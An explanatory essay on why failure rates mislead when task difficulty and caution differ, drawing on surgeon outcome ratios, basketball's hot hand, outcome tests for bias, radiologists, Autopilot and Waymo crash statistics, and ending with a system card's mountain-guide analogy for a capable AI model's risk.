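| | Easy and hard tasks | Observed failures | Expected failures | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90 and 10 | 2.8 | 1.35 + 0.75 = 2.1 | 1.33 |
| Expert | 55 and 45 | 2.8 | 0.825 + 3.375 = 4.2 | 0.67 |

The two had the same raw failure rate, but the expert's O/E is correctly half the novice's. This is because the novice fails a third more often than average at both kinds of task, and the expert a third less often at both. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) states, in a review of earlier statistical work, that comparing two O/E ratios may be valid only if each performer's failure rates are proportional to the average rates, as they are here.

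Suppose a surgeon fails on 2% of easy cases, like the novice, and 5% of hard ones, like the expert. The surgeon's overall failure rate then depends on the mix of easy and hard cases.

| Surgeon's case mix | Observed failures | Expected failures | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 easy, 10 hard | 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 | 1.35 + 0.75 = 2.1 | 1.10 |
| 10 easy, 90 hard | 0.2 + 4.5 = 4.7 | 0.15 + 6.75 = 6.9 | 0.68 |

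The surgeon looks 10% worse than average with mostly easy cases and 32% better with mostly hard ones, though nothing about the surgeon has changed. The overall ratio is an average of the surgeon's ratios on easy cases (1.33) and hard cases (0.67), weighted by expected failures. Easy cases account for 64% of the expected failures in the first row but only 2% in the second.

O/E ratios can put two surgeons in the wrong order. Suppose a second surgeon fails 10% more often than the first, on 2.2% of easy cases and 5.5% of hard ones. If the second surgeon has the 90 hard cases and the first has the 90 easy ones, the second scores 0.75 and the first scores 1.10, a worse score, even though every patient would be safer with the first. Roessler and colleagues prove that O/E ratios can't rule out this kind of mistake. They also quote the statistician Udny Yule, who warned in 1934 that the method was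 "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations".

Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, studied 4,393 bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those at the other 13 combined to justify comparing the hospital with that group. But some pairs of hospitals treated such different patients that comparing their scores directly would have been a mistake, even after adjusting for risk.

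The error may be small when comparing whole hospitals. Nicholl and colleagues' own method and O/E gave very similar results for the 146 English hospitals, and differed by at most 0.03 for nine centres that treated emergency patients. But large hospitals all treat a broad range of people. The patients of a newly qualified surgeon and a senior one in the same department may have much less in common, so comparing the two surgeons' scores could produce a larger error.

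### Difficulty missing from the records

Adjustment can remove only recorded difficulty. Suppose half of all hard patients are frail, and an average surgeon fails with 10% of the frail ones and 5% of the others. If the records omit frailty, the expected failure rate for every hard patient is 7.5%. An average surgeon whose colleagues send only frail patients then has an O/E of 1.33 on hard cases. Another average surgeon, who notices frailty and declines to operate on those patients, has an O/E of 0.67. The two are equally skilled, but their scores differ as much as the novice's and the expert's.

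Ferraris, Ferraris and Wehner looked for this kind of sorting among six surgeons who did 2,298 bypass operations at one American institution over four years. Of the 60 patients who died, 50 were in the quarter with the highest predicted risk. One surgeon had significantly more patients from that quarter than the other surgeons did, and two had significantly fewer. A risk score can correct for the differences in risk that it measures. But the researchers couldn't explain why patients went to particular surgeons, and whoever sent them may have noticed things the score left out.

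More detailed records help, but nobody can tell from the records alone whether they are detailed enough. If also matching patients on emergency admission halves the gap between surgeons' results, adding frailty might close the rest of the gap or reverse it.

### Tasks that novices never do

If novices never do the hard task, there is no direct evidence of how they would do at it. Researchers call this a lack of overlap, and an O/E ratio can hide it. Suppose the novice does 100 easy tasks, the expert still does 55 easy and 45 hard ones, and the averages come from only these two people. The average failure rate on hard tasks is then the expert's own 5%, so the expert looks average on them. The expert's O/E is 0.89 and the novice's is 1.22, which makes the expert's risk appear about 27% lower than the novice's, although it is 50% lower on any work they share.

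A statistical model can estimate the novice's failure rate on hard tasks by assuming that the difference in skill is the same as on easy ones. On easy tasks, the expert's odds of failure are about half the novice's. If that ratio holds on hard tasks, the novice would fail at about 9.6% of them, close to the true 10%. But the estimate depends entirely on the assumption, and a novice who has never opened a chest may be much worse at it than her record on simpler operations suggests.

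A little overlap can be more misleading than none if the few novices who do hard tasks are unusual. A hospital might let only its most gifted beginners try them. If those beginners fail 6% of the time and the expert fails 5% of the time, the expert's advantage will look small, even if the typical novice would fail twice as often as the expert. The error goes the other way if the novices are reckless. Coburn, Wallis and Baxter suggest in a 2018 editorial, *Links between age and sex of surgeons and patients' outcomes*, that surgical culture may push some young or male surgeons into risky operations beyond their comfort level, without colleagues to help. The records would then make inexperience look more dangerous than it would be for a cautious beginner.

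### Patients who arrive by chance

If an emergency rota is unrelated to how sick the patients are, each surgeon will on average get the same mix of patients, including differences nobody recorded. A researcher can then compare surgeons using only the rota and the results. But the comparison covers only work assigned this way, and a surgeon's record with burst appendixes may be a poor guide to how well she does planned cancer operations.

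Tsugawa and colleagues used this approach in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (2018), which covers 892,187 Medicare patients who had one of 20 major unplanned operations. The analysis allowed for differences between hospitals, so it in effect compared surgeons who worked at the same one. HospiMedica's *Fewer Deaths of Patients with Older Surgeons in ED* gives the adjusted death rates:

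| Surgeon's age | Patients who died |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6.6% |
| 40 to 49 | 6.5% |
| 50 to 59 | 6.4% |
| 60 or over | 6.3% |

The oldest surgeons have three fewer deaths per 1,000 operations than the youngest, a difference of about 0.05 units on the log-odds scale. Even this small advantage doesn't appear everywhere. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* combined ten studies of 29 kinds of operation and found 14% higher mortality among old surgeons' patients than among middle-aged surgeons' patients. The ten studies disagreed a good deal, so their average result is hard to interpret. In the hospitals studied by Han and Guidry, the most experienced surgeons had healthier patients, which is evidence against the idea that older surgeons get sicker patients when the operation is planned.

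Even if chance determines which surgeon a patient sees, the surgeon still decides whether to operate. According to Penn LDI, two identical emergency patients may get different treatment only because different surgeons are on call. Tsugawa and colleagues counted only people who had an operation, so a surgeon's choice of whom to operate on can affect the death rate they measured. Suppose 100 people arrive with a blocked bowel, and 60 of them need surgery. One surgeon operates on those 60, and six die, a death rate of 10%. Another operates on all 100 and loses the same six, plus one patient who would have recovered without surgery. The second surgeon has a lower death rate, 7%, even though one more patient died.

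Coburn and colleagues mention this problem and its opposite, in which a surgeon operates on someone who is certain to die and adds a death to her record. They recommend judging surgeons on every patient in their care, including those who had no operation. That would keep the benefit of chance assignment, because the rota determines who is in a surgeon's care but not whom she operates on.

Random assignment also doesn't help much when the numbers are small. Physician's Weekly describes a study in which 772 emergency patients were randomly assigned among 56 surgeons of differing experience. Less experienced surgeons' patients had more complications, but mortality was similar. With about 14 patients per surgeon, the study could not have detected a difference of three deaths per 1,000.

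### Rating surgeons on video

Researchers can also measure skill by watching people work. John Birkmeyer and colleagues did this in 2013 with 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan. According to The Incidental Economist, each surgeon submitted one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The researchers then compared the ratings with risk-adjusted complication rates among 10,343 patients.

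Complication rates were 14.5% for the low-skilled surgeons and 5.2% for the high-skilled ones, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB). The gap is about 1.1 on the log-odds scale, larger than the 0.7 between the invented novice and expert. The raters saw only the operation, so surgeons could not improve their ratings by choosing healthier patients, except perhaps for the patient in the video. Choosing healthier patients could still lower their complication rates, so the study needed to adjust those rates for patient risk.

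The ratings also help explain why years in practice have been a poor measure of skill. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the best surgeons did not necessarily have the longest careers, advanced training or experience at a teaching hospital. But the top group averaged 157 keyhole gastric bypasses a year, compared with 53 for the bottom group. Frequent practice may have made the top surgeons better, or good results may have brought them more patients. Either way, some of the gap in complications could come from other features of a busy practice, such as a more experienced team, rather than from the surgeon's skill.

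The surgeons were volunteers who chose their own videos, so the ratings probably reflect how well they can operate rather than how well they usually do. A rating may also apply only to the operation in the video. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* checked whether the bypass ratings predicted results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach. Complication rates showed no clear pattern, at 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. This is evidence against giving each surgeon a single skill score, even within weight-loss surgery.

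The ratings also did not predict everything patients care about. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) found that a surgeon's skill made no difference to weight loss a year later, or to most related illnesses. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published Birkmeyer's study, objected that gastric bypass is fairly standardised and that skill might matter less in other operations. That objection now looks weaker, because a later study found a link in a different operation. In that study, 17 surgeons submitted videos of an operation to remove the right side of the colon, and their skill scores were associated with about 26% of the variation in complication rates.

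Video ratings measure skill, but they don't show how often a highly rated surgeon would fail with a particular kind of patient. To estimate that risk, a hospital still has to link the ratings to results, which have all the earlier problems with case mix.

### The hot hand in basketball

Professional basketball comes close to having a difficulty rating for every shot. Players and fans have long believed that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no sign of this in the records of the Philadelphia 76ers, and psychologists came to treat the belief as a classic error. But their analysis assumed that players on a streak don't choose harder shots than usual.

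*Heat Check* (Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein, 2014) tested that assumption on more than 83,000 shots from the 2012–2013 season. Cameras in 15 arenas recorded the positions of every player and the ball 25 times a second. The researchers used this data to estimate the chance that each shot would go in, given the shooter, the type and location of the shot, the nearest defender's position and height, and the state of the game. They checked the model by fitting it to the first half of the season and predicting the second. It was accurate except for some very difficult shots, which went in more often than predicted.

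They called a player hot if he had made more of his last four shots than the model predicted. This is like O/E, but it subtracts the expected number instead of dividing by it. Accounting for difficulty matters because a player can make several easy shots in a row without any extra skill. In one example, Thad Young made five layups and dunks in a row, but his expected rate on them was 87%. Klay Thompson made only three of five very hard shots, but he beat his expected rate by more than Young did.

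Shots got harder during hot streaks. For each extra shot a player had made out of his last four, he took the next from about seven inches farther away, with the nearest defender about half an inch closer. He was also more likely to take his team's next shot. Defenders probably caused some of this, since they may believe in the hot hand too. Csapo, Avugos and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of perceived streakiness on the shot-taking behaviour of basketball players*, found the same rise in difficulty across 1,216 games.

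Without adjusting for shot difficulty, Bocskocsky and colleagues found that hot players were no more likely than usual to make the next shot. After adjusting for it, they found that each shot made beyond expectation in the last four raised the chance of making the next by 0.53 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 1.2% for a typical player, who makes about 45% of his shots. If the estimate is right, hot players briefly became slightly better but took harder shots, which cancelled the gain, so *b*, in the terms used for surgeons, was about 1.

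The result is fragile. When the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the next shot but not of the previous four, hot players seemed to get worse. The cameras didn't track arms, so a defender with a hand in the shooter's face looked the same in the data as one with his hands down. Csapo and Raab (2014), in *Hand down, Man down*, took account of whether defenders raised their hands. They also found that shots became harder during streaks, but they found no hot hand even after allowing for defensive pressure. Bocskocsky and colleagues say that a better statistical model might make their small effect insignificant.

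A version of the biased overlap problem also arises here. If players take hard shots mainly when they are hot, the records will make those shots look easier than they would be for the same player on an ordinary day. The researchers point out that this would hide part of a real hot hand rather than create a false one. Even with cameras on every attempt, they had to estimate a shot's difficulty from the results of players who had chosen to take it.

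### Surgeons who know they are being scored

Surgeons have more reason than basketball players to worry about how a hard case will affect their O/E ratio. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery in 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1991, adjusted for how sick the patients were. If the adjustment were perfect, refusing very sick patients would not improve a surgeon's expected score. But one unlucky death can change a small record a lot. A surgeon with 100 patients and an expected death rate of 2% has an O/E of 1 if two patients die and 1.5 if three die.

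Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, review the evidence on whether surgeons turned patients away because their results were published. In a New York survey, 67% of heart surgeons admitted refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the effect on their ratings. In Pennsylvania, which also published results, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

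The evidence from patient records is strongest for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a balloon. In a survey of New York cardiologists, 79% said the published reports influenced whether they offered the procedure to high-risk patients. One study compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with patients in six nearby states that did not.

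| | Odds in states that published results, compared with those that did not |
|---|---|
| Having an angioplasty | 19% lower |
| Death among patients who had one | 29% lower |
| Death among patients who did not | 30% higher |
| Death among all heart attack patients | 21% higher |

A separate study of Medicare patients found that fewer had angioplasty in states that published results, but overall heart attack mortality was about the same as in other states. Anyone who looked only at angioplasty records would have concluded that publishing them saved lives, though the states may have differed in other ways.

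Records of bypass surgery mostly don't support the surveys. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of high-risk patients having bypasses in New York rose by 73%, and the number of low-risk patients by 11%. The share of New York's Medicare patients who left the state for a bypass fell after publication began. An earlier study had found that more New Yorkers, and sicker ones, were going to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, but its 482 patients were less than 1% of the New Yorkers who had bypasses in those years. In north-west England, the share of bypass patients who were high-risk rose from 15.4% to 18.2% after hospitals and surgeons began publishing their results.

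In 1997, Hannan, Siu and Kumar tested whether treating high-risk patients worsened surgeons' risk-adjusted death rates. They calculated these rates for 87 New York surgeons and 31 hospitals from 1990 to 1992. The rate was 2.94% for high-risk patients and 3.02% for the rest, so on average, taking the sickest patients did not raise a surgeon's rate. For 41 of the 87 surgeons, including high-risk patients lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that New York's adjustment was roughly fair. We can't tell from it whether surgeons refused patients, because they may have distrusted the adjustment anyway, and the figures leave out the patients they refused.

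A rise in the number of high-risk patients isn't conclusive either, because a hospital can raise its expected deaths by recording patients' illnesses more thoroughly or by exaggerating them. In the New York angioplasty survey, 88% of cardiologists thought this kind of gaming occurred. If it also happened in bypass surgery, patients could look sicker on paper while surgeons were turning the sickest away.

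The surveys and the records could both be right if patients refused by one surgeon went to another. In the New York survey, surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 operations a year were more likely to refuse patients. Those patients may have gone to busier surgeons, which would fit Glance's finding that sicker patients tended to have better surgeons. After California published its results, hospitals with unusually high death rates also began operating on healthier patients. Doctors who changed their referrals because of the reports probably account for little of this shift. In a survey of 317 New York cardiologists, only 25% said the reports had a moderate or substantial influence on where they sent patients (Newswise, 2013).

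If refused patients do reach a better surgeon, publishing death rates makes patients safer but also widens the difference in case mix that the adjustment has to correct. If they get no operation, some die who might have lived, and their deaths don't count in any surgeon's score. A register of operations can't show which happened, because it includes only patients whom a surgeon agreed to operate on.

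## Telling skill apart from caution

Comparing surgeons on equally sick patients, or pilots in the same weather, can show who is safer on a given task, but not who is more cautious. A mediocre surgeon who prepares thoroughly may do as well as a gifted one who doesn't. Two surgeons may also get the same results with equally sick patients, even though one refuses any new patient whose risk of dying is above 5% and the other will operate at 20%.

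### Five tasks and a limit of 5%

Suppose a novice and an expert can each choose from five tasks of equal value and equal stakes. The expert has half the novice's risk on every task. Both refuse any task with a risk above 5%, their acceptance threshold. These figures are invented.

| Task | Novice's risk | Expert's risk | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | Both |
| B | 2% | 1% | Both |
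| C | 3% | 1.5% | Both |
| D | 8% | 4% | Expert only |
| E | 20% | 10% | Neither |

The novice takes three tasks at an average risk of 2%, and the expert takes four at an average of 1.75%. The expert does harder work, but the two are equally cautious and have nearly the same failure rate. A researcher would need more than 40,000 attempts from each to tell the rates apart reliably.

If the expert instead accepted risks of up to 10%, she would take all five tasks at an average risk of 3.4%. She would then be less cautious than the novice. But her risk on any task they shared would still be half the novice's, so a like-for-like comparison can't show whether her limit is 5% or 10%.

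### Two opposite conclusions from a flat rate

When someone's skill improves and their accident rate stays flat, people sometimes conclude that they have become less cautious. The full argument is:

1. She is more skilled, so with the same care she would fail less often at her old tasks.
2. She fails as often as before.
3. Her tasks must therefore have become harder.
4. People take harder tasks only if they have become willing to accept more risk.
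5. She has therefore become less cautious.

The main mistake is in step 4. The expert takes task D because her risk is 4%, which is within her limit. The novice has the same limit but refuses the task because the novice's risk is 8%, which exceeds it. Step 3 can also be wrong, since the expert may be doing her old tasks less carefully, like a climber who stops checking knots. In that case she has become less cautious, but the harder tasks are not the reason.

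Other people look at the same flat rate and find it reassuring. They argue:

1. Her failure rate has not risen.
2. If she had become less cautious, it would have risen.
3. Her caution has therefore kept pace with her skill.

Here step 2 is wrong, because greater skill can hide a loss of caution. Suppose training cuts the novice's risk on each task by 70%. The five tasks now carry risks of 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.9%, 2.4% and 6%. If she takes all of them, her average risk is 2.04%, close to the 2% she started with. But she has accepted a 6% risk on task E, which her old limit would have ruled out.

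Both arguments also leave out how bad a failure would be. A climber who accepts a 5% chance of falling when a rope will catch her, and later accepts the same chance without a rope, has become far less cautious, even though she falls at the same rate.

### Why average risk does not reveal the limit

Average risk covers every task a person accepts, including many well below the limit. If the expert with the 5% limit did task A another 20 times, her average risk would fall from 1.75% to about 0.7%, but she would still refuse the same tasks. The riskiest task she accepts and the safest one she refuses are better evidence of her limit.

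Researchers studying discrimination have the same problem. The economist Gary Becker proposed judging lenders' decisions by how often the loans were repaid, and others later applied this "outcome test" to police searches. If officers find drugs or weapons less often when they search one group, the test suggests that they search that group on weaker evidence.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an invented example in which the outcome test misleads. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying something illegal, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, they succeed in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The test suggests bias against black drivers, although the officers used the same threshold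 for everyone. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the average success rate depends on drivers well above the threshold. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) points out that equal success rates can mislead too, because officers may still be searching one group on less evidence.

Even knowing how often officers search each group, and how often those searches succeed, doesn't always show which group they are biased against. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and succeed in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, which would be bias against red drivers, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, which would be bias against blue drivers.

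Sometimes the two rates are enough to tell who has the higher limit. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that, under one condition, at least one of the decision rate and the success rate must point in the right direction, so if both point the same way, the conclusion is correct. In the five-task example, the expert who takes every task accepts more than the novice and fails more often at those she accepts. Both differences suggest that she has a higher limit, which is right. The expert who takes four tasks also accepts more than the novice but fails less often, so the test rightly reaches no conclusion.

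The condition is roughly that the riskier a task is, the more likely it is to come from one particular person's list rather than the other's. Gaebler and Goel found that this approximately held in data on lending, education and criminal justice. The condition could easily fail where colleagues sort the work. Suppose doctors send an expert surgeon ten patients, each with a 4% risk of failure if she operates, while a novice gets an unsorted ten, four with a 1% risk and six with a 20% risk. Both surgeons refuse anyone whose risk is above 5%. The expert accepts all ten and has a 4% failure rate, while the novice accepts four and has a 1% failure rate. By this test, the expert would count as less cautious, although both have the same limit. The test also requires a record of refusals.

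*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* describes another approach, comparing only the cases where the decision-maker could have gone either way. The five tasks contain too few of these cases. The novice accepted a 3% risk and refused an 8% risk, so her limit is somewhere between the two. The expert accepted 4% and refused 10%. If we hadn't been told that both limits were 5%, we couldn't say which of them was more cautious, even with a complete list of the tasks each accepted and refused.

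All this assumes that people choose tasks by their risk. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that the validity of an outcome test depends on how closely decisions are linked to outcomes. The climbers in Sicily preferred sites with good scenery as well as low risk, so if one of them turned down a safe but ugly crag, we couldn't infer her attitude to danger from that choice.

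### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

A difference in skill can also look like a difference in caution. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia in many patients seems cautious, because treating a healthy person with antibiotics is usually less harmful than sending a sick one home. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested whether radiologists diagnose pneumonia at different rates only because of their preferences, meaning how much worse they consider a missed case than a false diagnosis.

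*The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, describes a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads an X-ray. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. On average, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in preferences.

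An invented example shows why this points to skill. Two radiologists each see 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in nine patients, eight of them correctly, and misses two cases. The second diagnoses it in twelve, seven of them correctly, and misses three. If they were equally good at reading X-rays, the second could not have missed more cases while diagnosing more patients. She may be diagnosing more patients only because she is less sure who is ill, even though the number of diagnoses alone would make her look more cautious.

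Chan and colleagues also estimated skill and preferences separately, which required more assumptions. They measured skill by the correlation between a radiologist's reading of the evidence and whether the patient had pneumonia. This correlation ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and the ratio ranged from 5.6 to 7.9. Because a missed case is so much worse, a less skilled radiologist does better to diagnose more patients.

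| If radiologists no longer differed in | Fall in variation in diagnosis rates | Fall in variation in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Preferences | 29% | No significant change |

These results depend on patients reaching radiologists by chance. A radiologist who got sicker patients would diagnose more cases and miss more, even with average skill. The researchers found that patients' characteristics did little to predict who read their X-rays.

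The study's measure of skill includes effort, which is a bigger problem for separating skill from caution. The more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them. Taking more time counts as caution in this comparison, so some of the 39% may be due to caution rather than ability.

The distinction matters when a hospital wants to reduce the variation. In the researchers' simulations, making every radiologist use the same diagnostic threshold led to worse outcomes, because the less skilled ones could no longer make up for their uncertainty by diagnosing more patients. Similarly, in the five-task example, if a manager decided the novice was too timid and made her take the expert's four tasks, her failure rate would rise from 2% to 3.5%.

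### Signs of caution

People often don't choose their work. A surgeon on call operates on whoever arrives that night, and a trainee may take a difficult case because her consultant told her to. Doing a hard task is evidence about someone's caution only if they could have refused it, though how they did it can still be evidence even when they couldn't.

The following behaviour is better evidence of caution than an accident rate, but each kind has other possible explanations.

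| Sign of greater caution | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Declining a task when a colleague with the same personal risk would accept it | The task is worth less to her, or a failure would cost her more |
| Keeping a larger margin, such as extra fuel or an easier route | A rule requires it |
| Preparing longer and checking more | She needs longer to reach the same standard |
| Calling for help sooner | She is less skilled, or help is closer |
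| Turning back sooner when conditions worsen | She is less able to cope with them |

Refusals need careful interpretation. A surgeon whose death rates are published may turn away very sick patients to protect her record rather than the patients.

"Personal risk" here means the chance that a particular person will fail. Offering everyone the same task doesn't hold this risk constant. In the truck simulator test described earlier, a driver who is slow to rule out a manoeuvre may accept more risk, or may be better at driving a truck. To separate the two, a researcher could first find manoeuvres that each driver gets wrong 5% of the time, then see which drivers are willing to attempt them.

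Some signs of caution depend less on skill. Almost any climber can redo a badly tied knot, so the two inches of spare rope that the woman in Québec left on hers were fairly good evidence about her caution that day. Turning back is harder to interpret, because a pilot who often turns round in bad weather may be careful in the air or careless about checking the forecast before she leaves.

### Confidence and perceived risk

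People can act only on the risk they perceive, and confidence can change how much they perceive. In *Risk Judgments in Climbers*, Chamarro, Rovira and colleagues gave 134 climbers the same 16 imaginary ascents. The climbers were candidates for the Spanish national team and their instructors, with an average of nearly 11 years' experience. Each scenario specified whether the route was easy or difficult, whether the weather was good or bad, whether the climber had the right equipment and whether the climber felt confident. The climbers rated how worried they would be in each one, from 0 to 10.

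Average worry ranged from 1.9 in the most favourable scenario to 9.7 in the worst. Feeling confident lowered worry by about 2.2 points on both easy and difficult routes, while a difficult route raised it by about 1.9. So on average, the climbers were slightly less worried about a difficult route when they felt confident than about an easy one when they didn't. This might help explain why confident climbers attempt harder routes.

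The climbers still took the weather into account when they felt confident. When they had the right equipment, bad weather raised their worry by 2.2 points if they felt confident and 1.3 points if they didn't. Chamarro and colleagues think expert climbers can tell confidence and risk apart, but are concerned that when everything looks favourable, a confident climber might start up an exposed route without planning how to escape if the weather turned.

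The experiment can't show that skilled climbers are less cautious, because it included no novices and the climbers were told how confident to feel. Worry is also different from estimating the chance of an accident or deciding to climb. In the earlier studies reviewed in *Mapping Risk Judgment and Risk Taking in Mountain Hiking* (Fruchart and Rulence-Pâques, 2022), people usually took fewer risks when they thought the danger was greater, but some studies found no relation, and skateboarders who saw more risk took more of it. Fruchart and Rulence-Pâques therefore asked 395 students two questions about each imaginary hike, how risky it was and how willing they would be to go.

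Low worry doesn't necessarily show a lack of caution, because an expert who sees less risk than a novice may be right. The expert correctly puts her risk on task D at 4%, so taking it is consistent with her 5% limit, even though a novice would face an 8% risk. But this reasoning holds only if the lower estimate is accurate. A novice who wrongly believed she had the expert's skill would also take task D, thinking its risk was 4% when it was 8%. Her limit would still be 5%, but she would be taking risks that she would refuse if she knew their true size.

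Surgeons' estimates show how large such errors can be. *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016) gave 767 surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. HealthExec reports that one surgeon might see no risk of a major complication from an operation that another thought was certain to cause one. Differences in skill could hardly explain such a gap. Surgeons were more likely to operate when they thought surgery would help more or that not operating was riskier, so some who seemed bold may have judged the risks and benefits differently.

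Better information can reduce these differences without changing anyone's attitude to risk. ECRI's *Use of a Risk Calculator Could Improve Judgment of Operative Risk* (2016) describes a related experiment in which 395 surgeons saw figures from a risk calculator and 384 did not. Those who saw the figures estimated risk more accurately, and their estimates varied less.

A surgeon can also check her estimates against her results. If she expects complications in 4% of 200 patients, she should see about eight. If she sees 16, her estimates are probably too low, because a true rate of 4% would produce at least that many complications less than 1% of the time. A climber can't check her estimate of the risk of a fatal fall this way, because such falls are too rare.

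## AI agents given harder and higher-stakes work

Hard cases can make a good surgeon's record look worse than a mediocre surgeon's. Easy work makes a record look better than it should, as it did for several years with a well-known driver-assistance system.

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. They compared cars using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, to cars that people drove themselves, aided by safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In the reports up to March 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile.

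*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) showed that most of this advantage came from the roads where Autopilot was used. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as motorways, compared with 30% of ordinary driving miles. A separate study of about 3,500 American drivers found that they crashed twice as often per mile on other roads as on motorways. With those figures, Autopilot would look 37% safer than ordinary driving even if it had no effect on safety. When Goodall applied both sets of crash rates to the same mix of roads, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

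Even the 10% is doubtful, because it is an average over 11 quarters, and Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate in two of them. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a motorway, when crashes are more likely, so its miles may be easier than other motorway miles. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla changed the underlying figures in January 2022, when it revised its past reports to fit new categories. We can't apply the 10% to today's cars, but the calculation shows how large an error the choice of roads can produce.

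### Robotaxis on matched streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average local drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, an O/E ratio of 0.05.

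Waymo estimates the expected number of crashes from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This method measures a street's difficulty by how often a reference performer, here the average local driver, crashes there.

| Area | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
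|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's raw crash rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its advantage over human drivers is also larger there. If the company moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall crash rate would rise even though it would prevent more crashes per mile.

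The table also shows that streets that are hard for people aren't necessarily as hard for software. San Francisco is more than three times as dangerous as Phoenix for human drivers but only 1.2 times as dangerous for Waymo. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Its overall O/E ratio therefore depends on where it drives, as with the surgeon who looked worse than average on easy cases and better on hard ones.

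The matching is incomplete. The data on human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and people crash more often late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison is with current traffic rather than with a careful, sober driver. Analysts also object that the cars use only urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo compiles the figures itself, though it uses peer-reviewed methods and crash reports that federal regulators require. It doesn't correct the human drivers' serious-injury rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which probably favours the human drivers. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a nineteenfold difference in serious crashes.

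Motorway driving needs a separate benchmark. Otherwise, a robotaxi company that started using motorways could gain the same unearned advantage as Autopilot. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, calculated separate human crash rates for motorways and city streets using data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas.

### The mountain guide

Waymo's comparison is possible because people drive the same streets and the police record many of their crashes. AI agents that write software or manage computer systems do a much wider range of tasks, and there is seldom a record of how often people fail at those tasks.

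In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended, but also as probably the model with the greatest alignment-related risk.

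To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compares the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. Clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can take them to more remote and dangerous places. Anthropic says these differences "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

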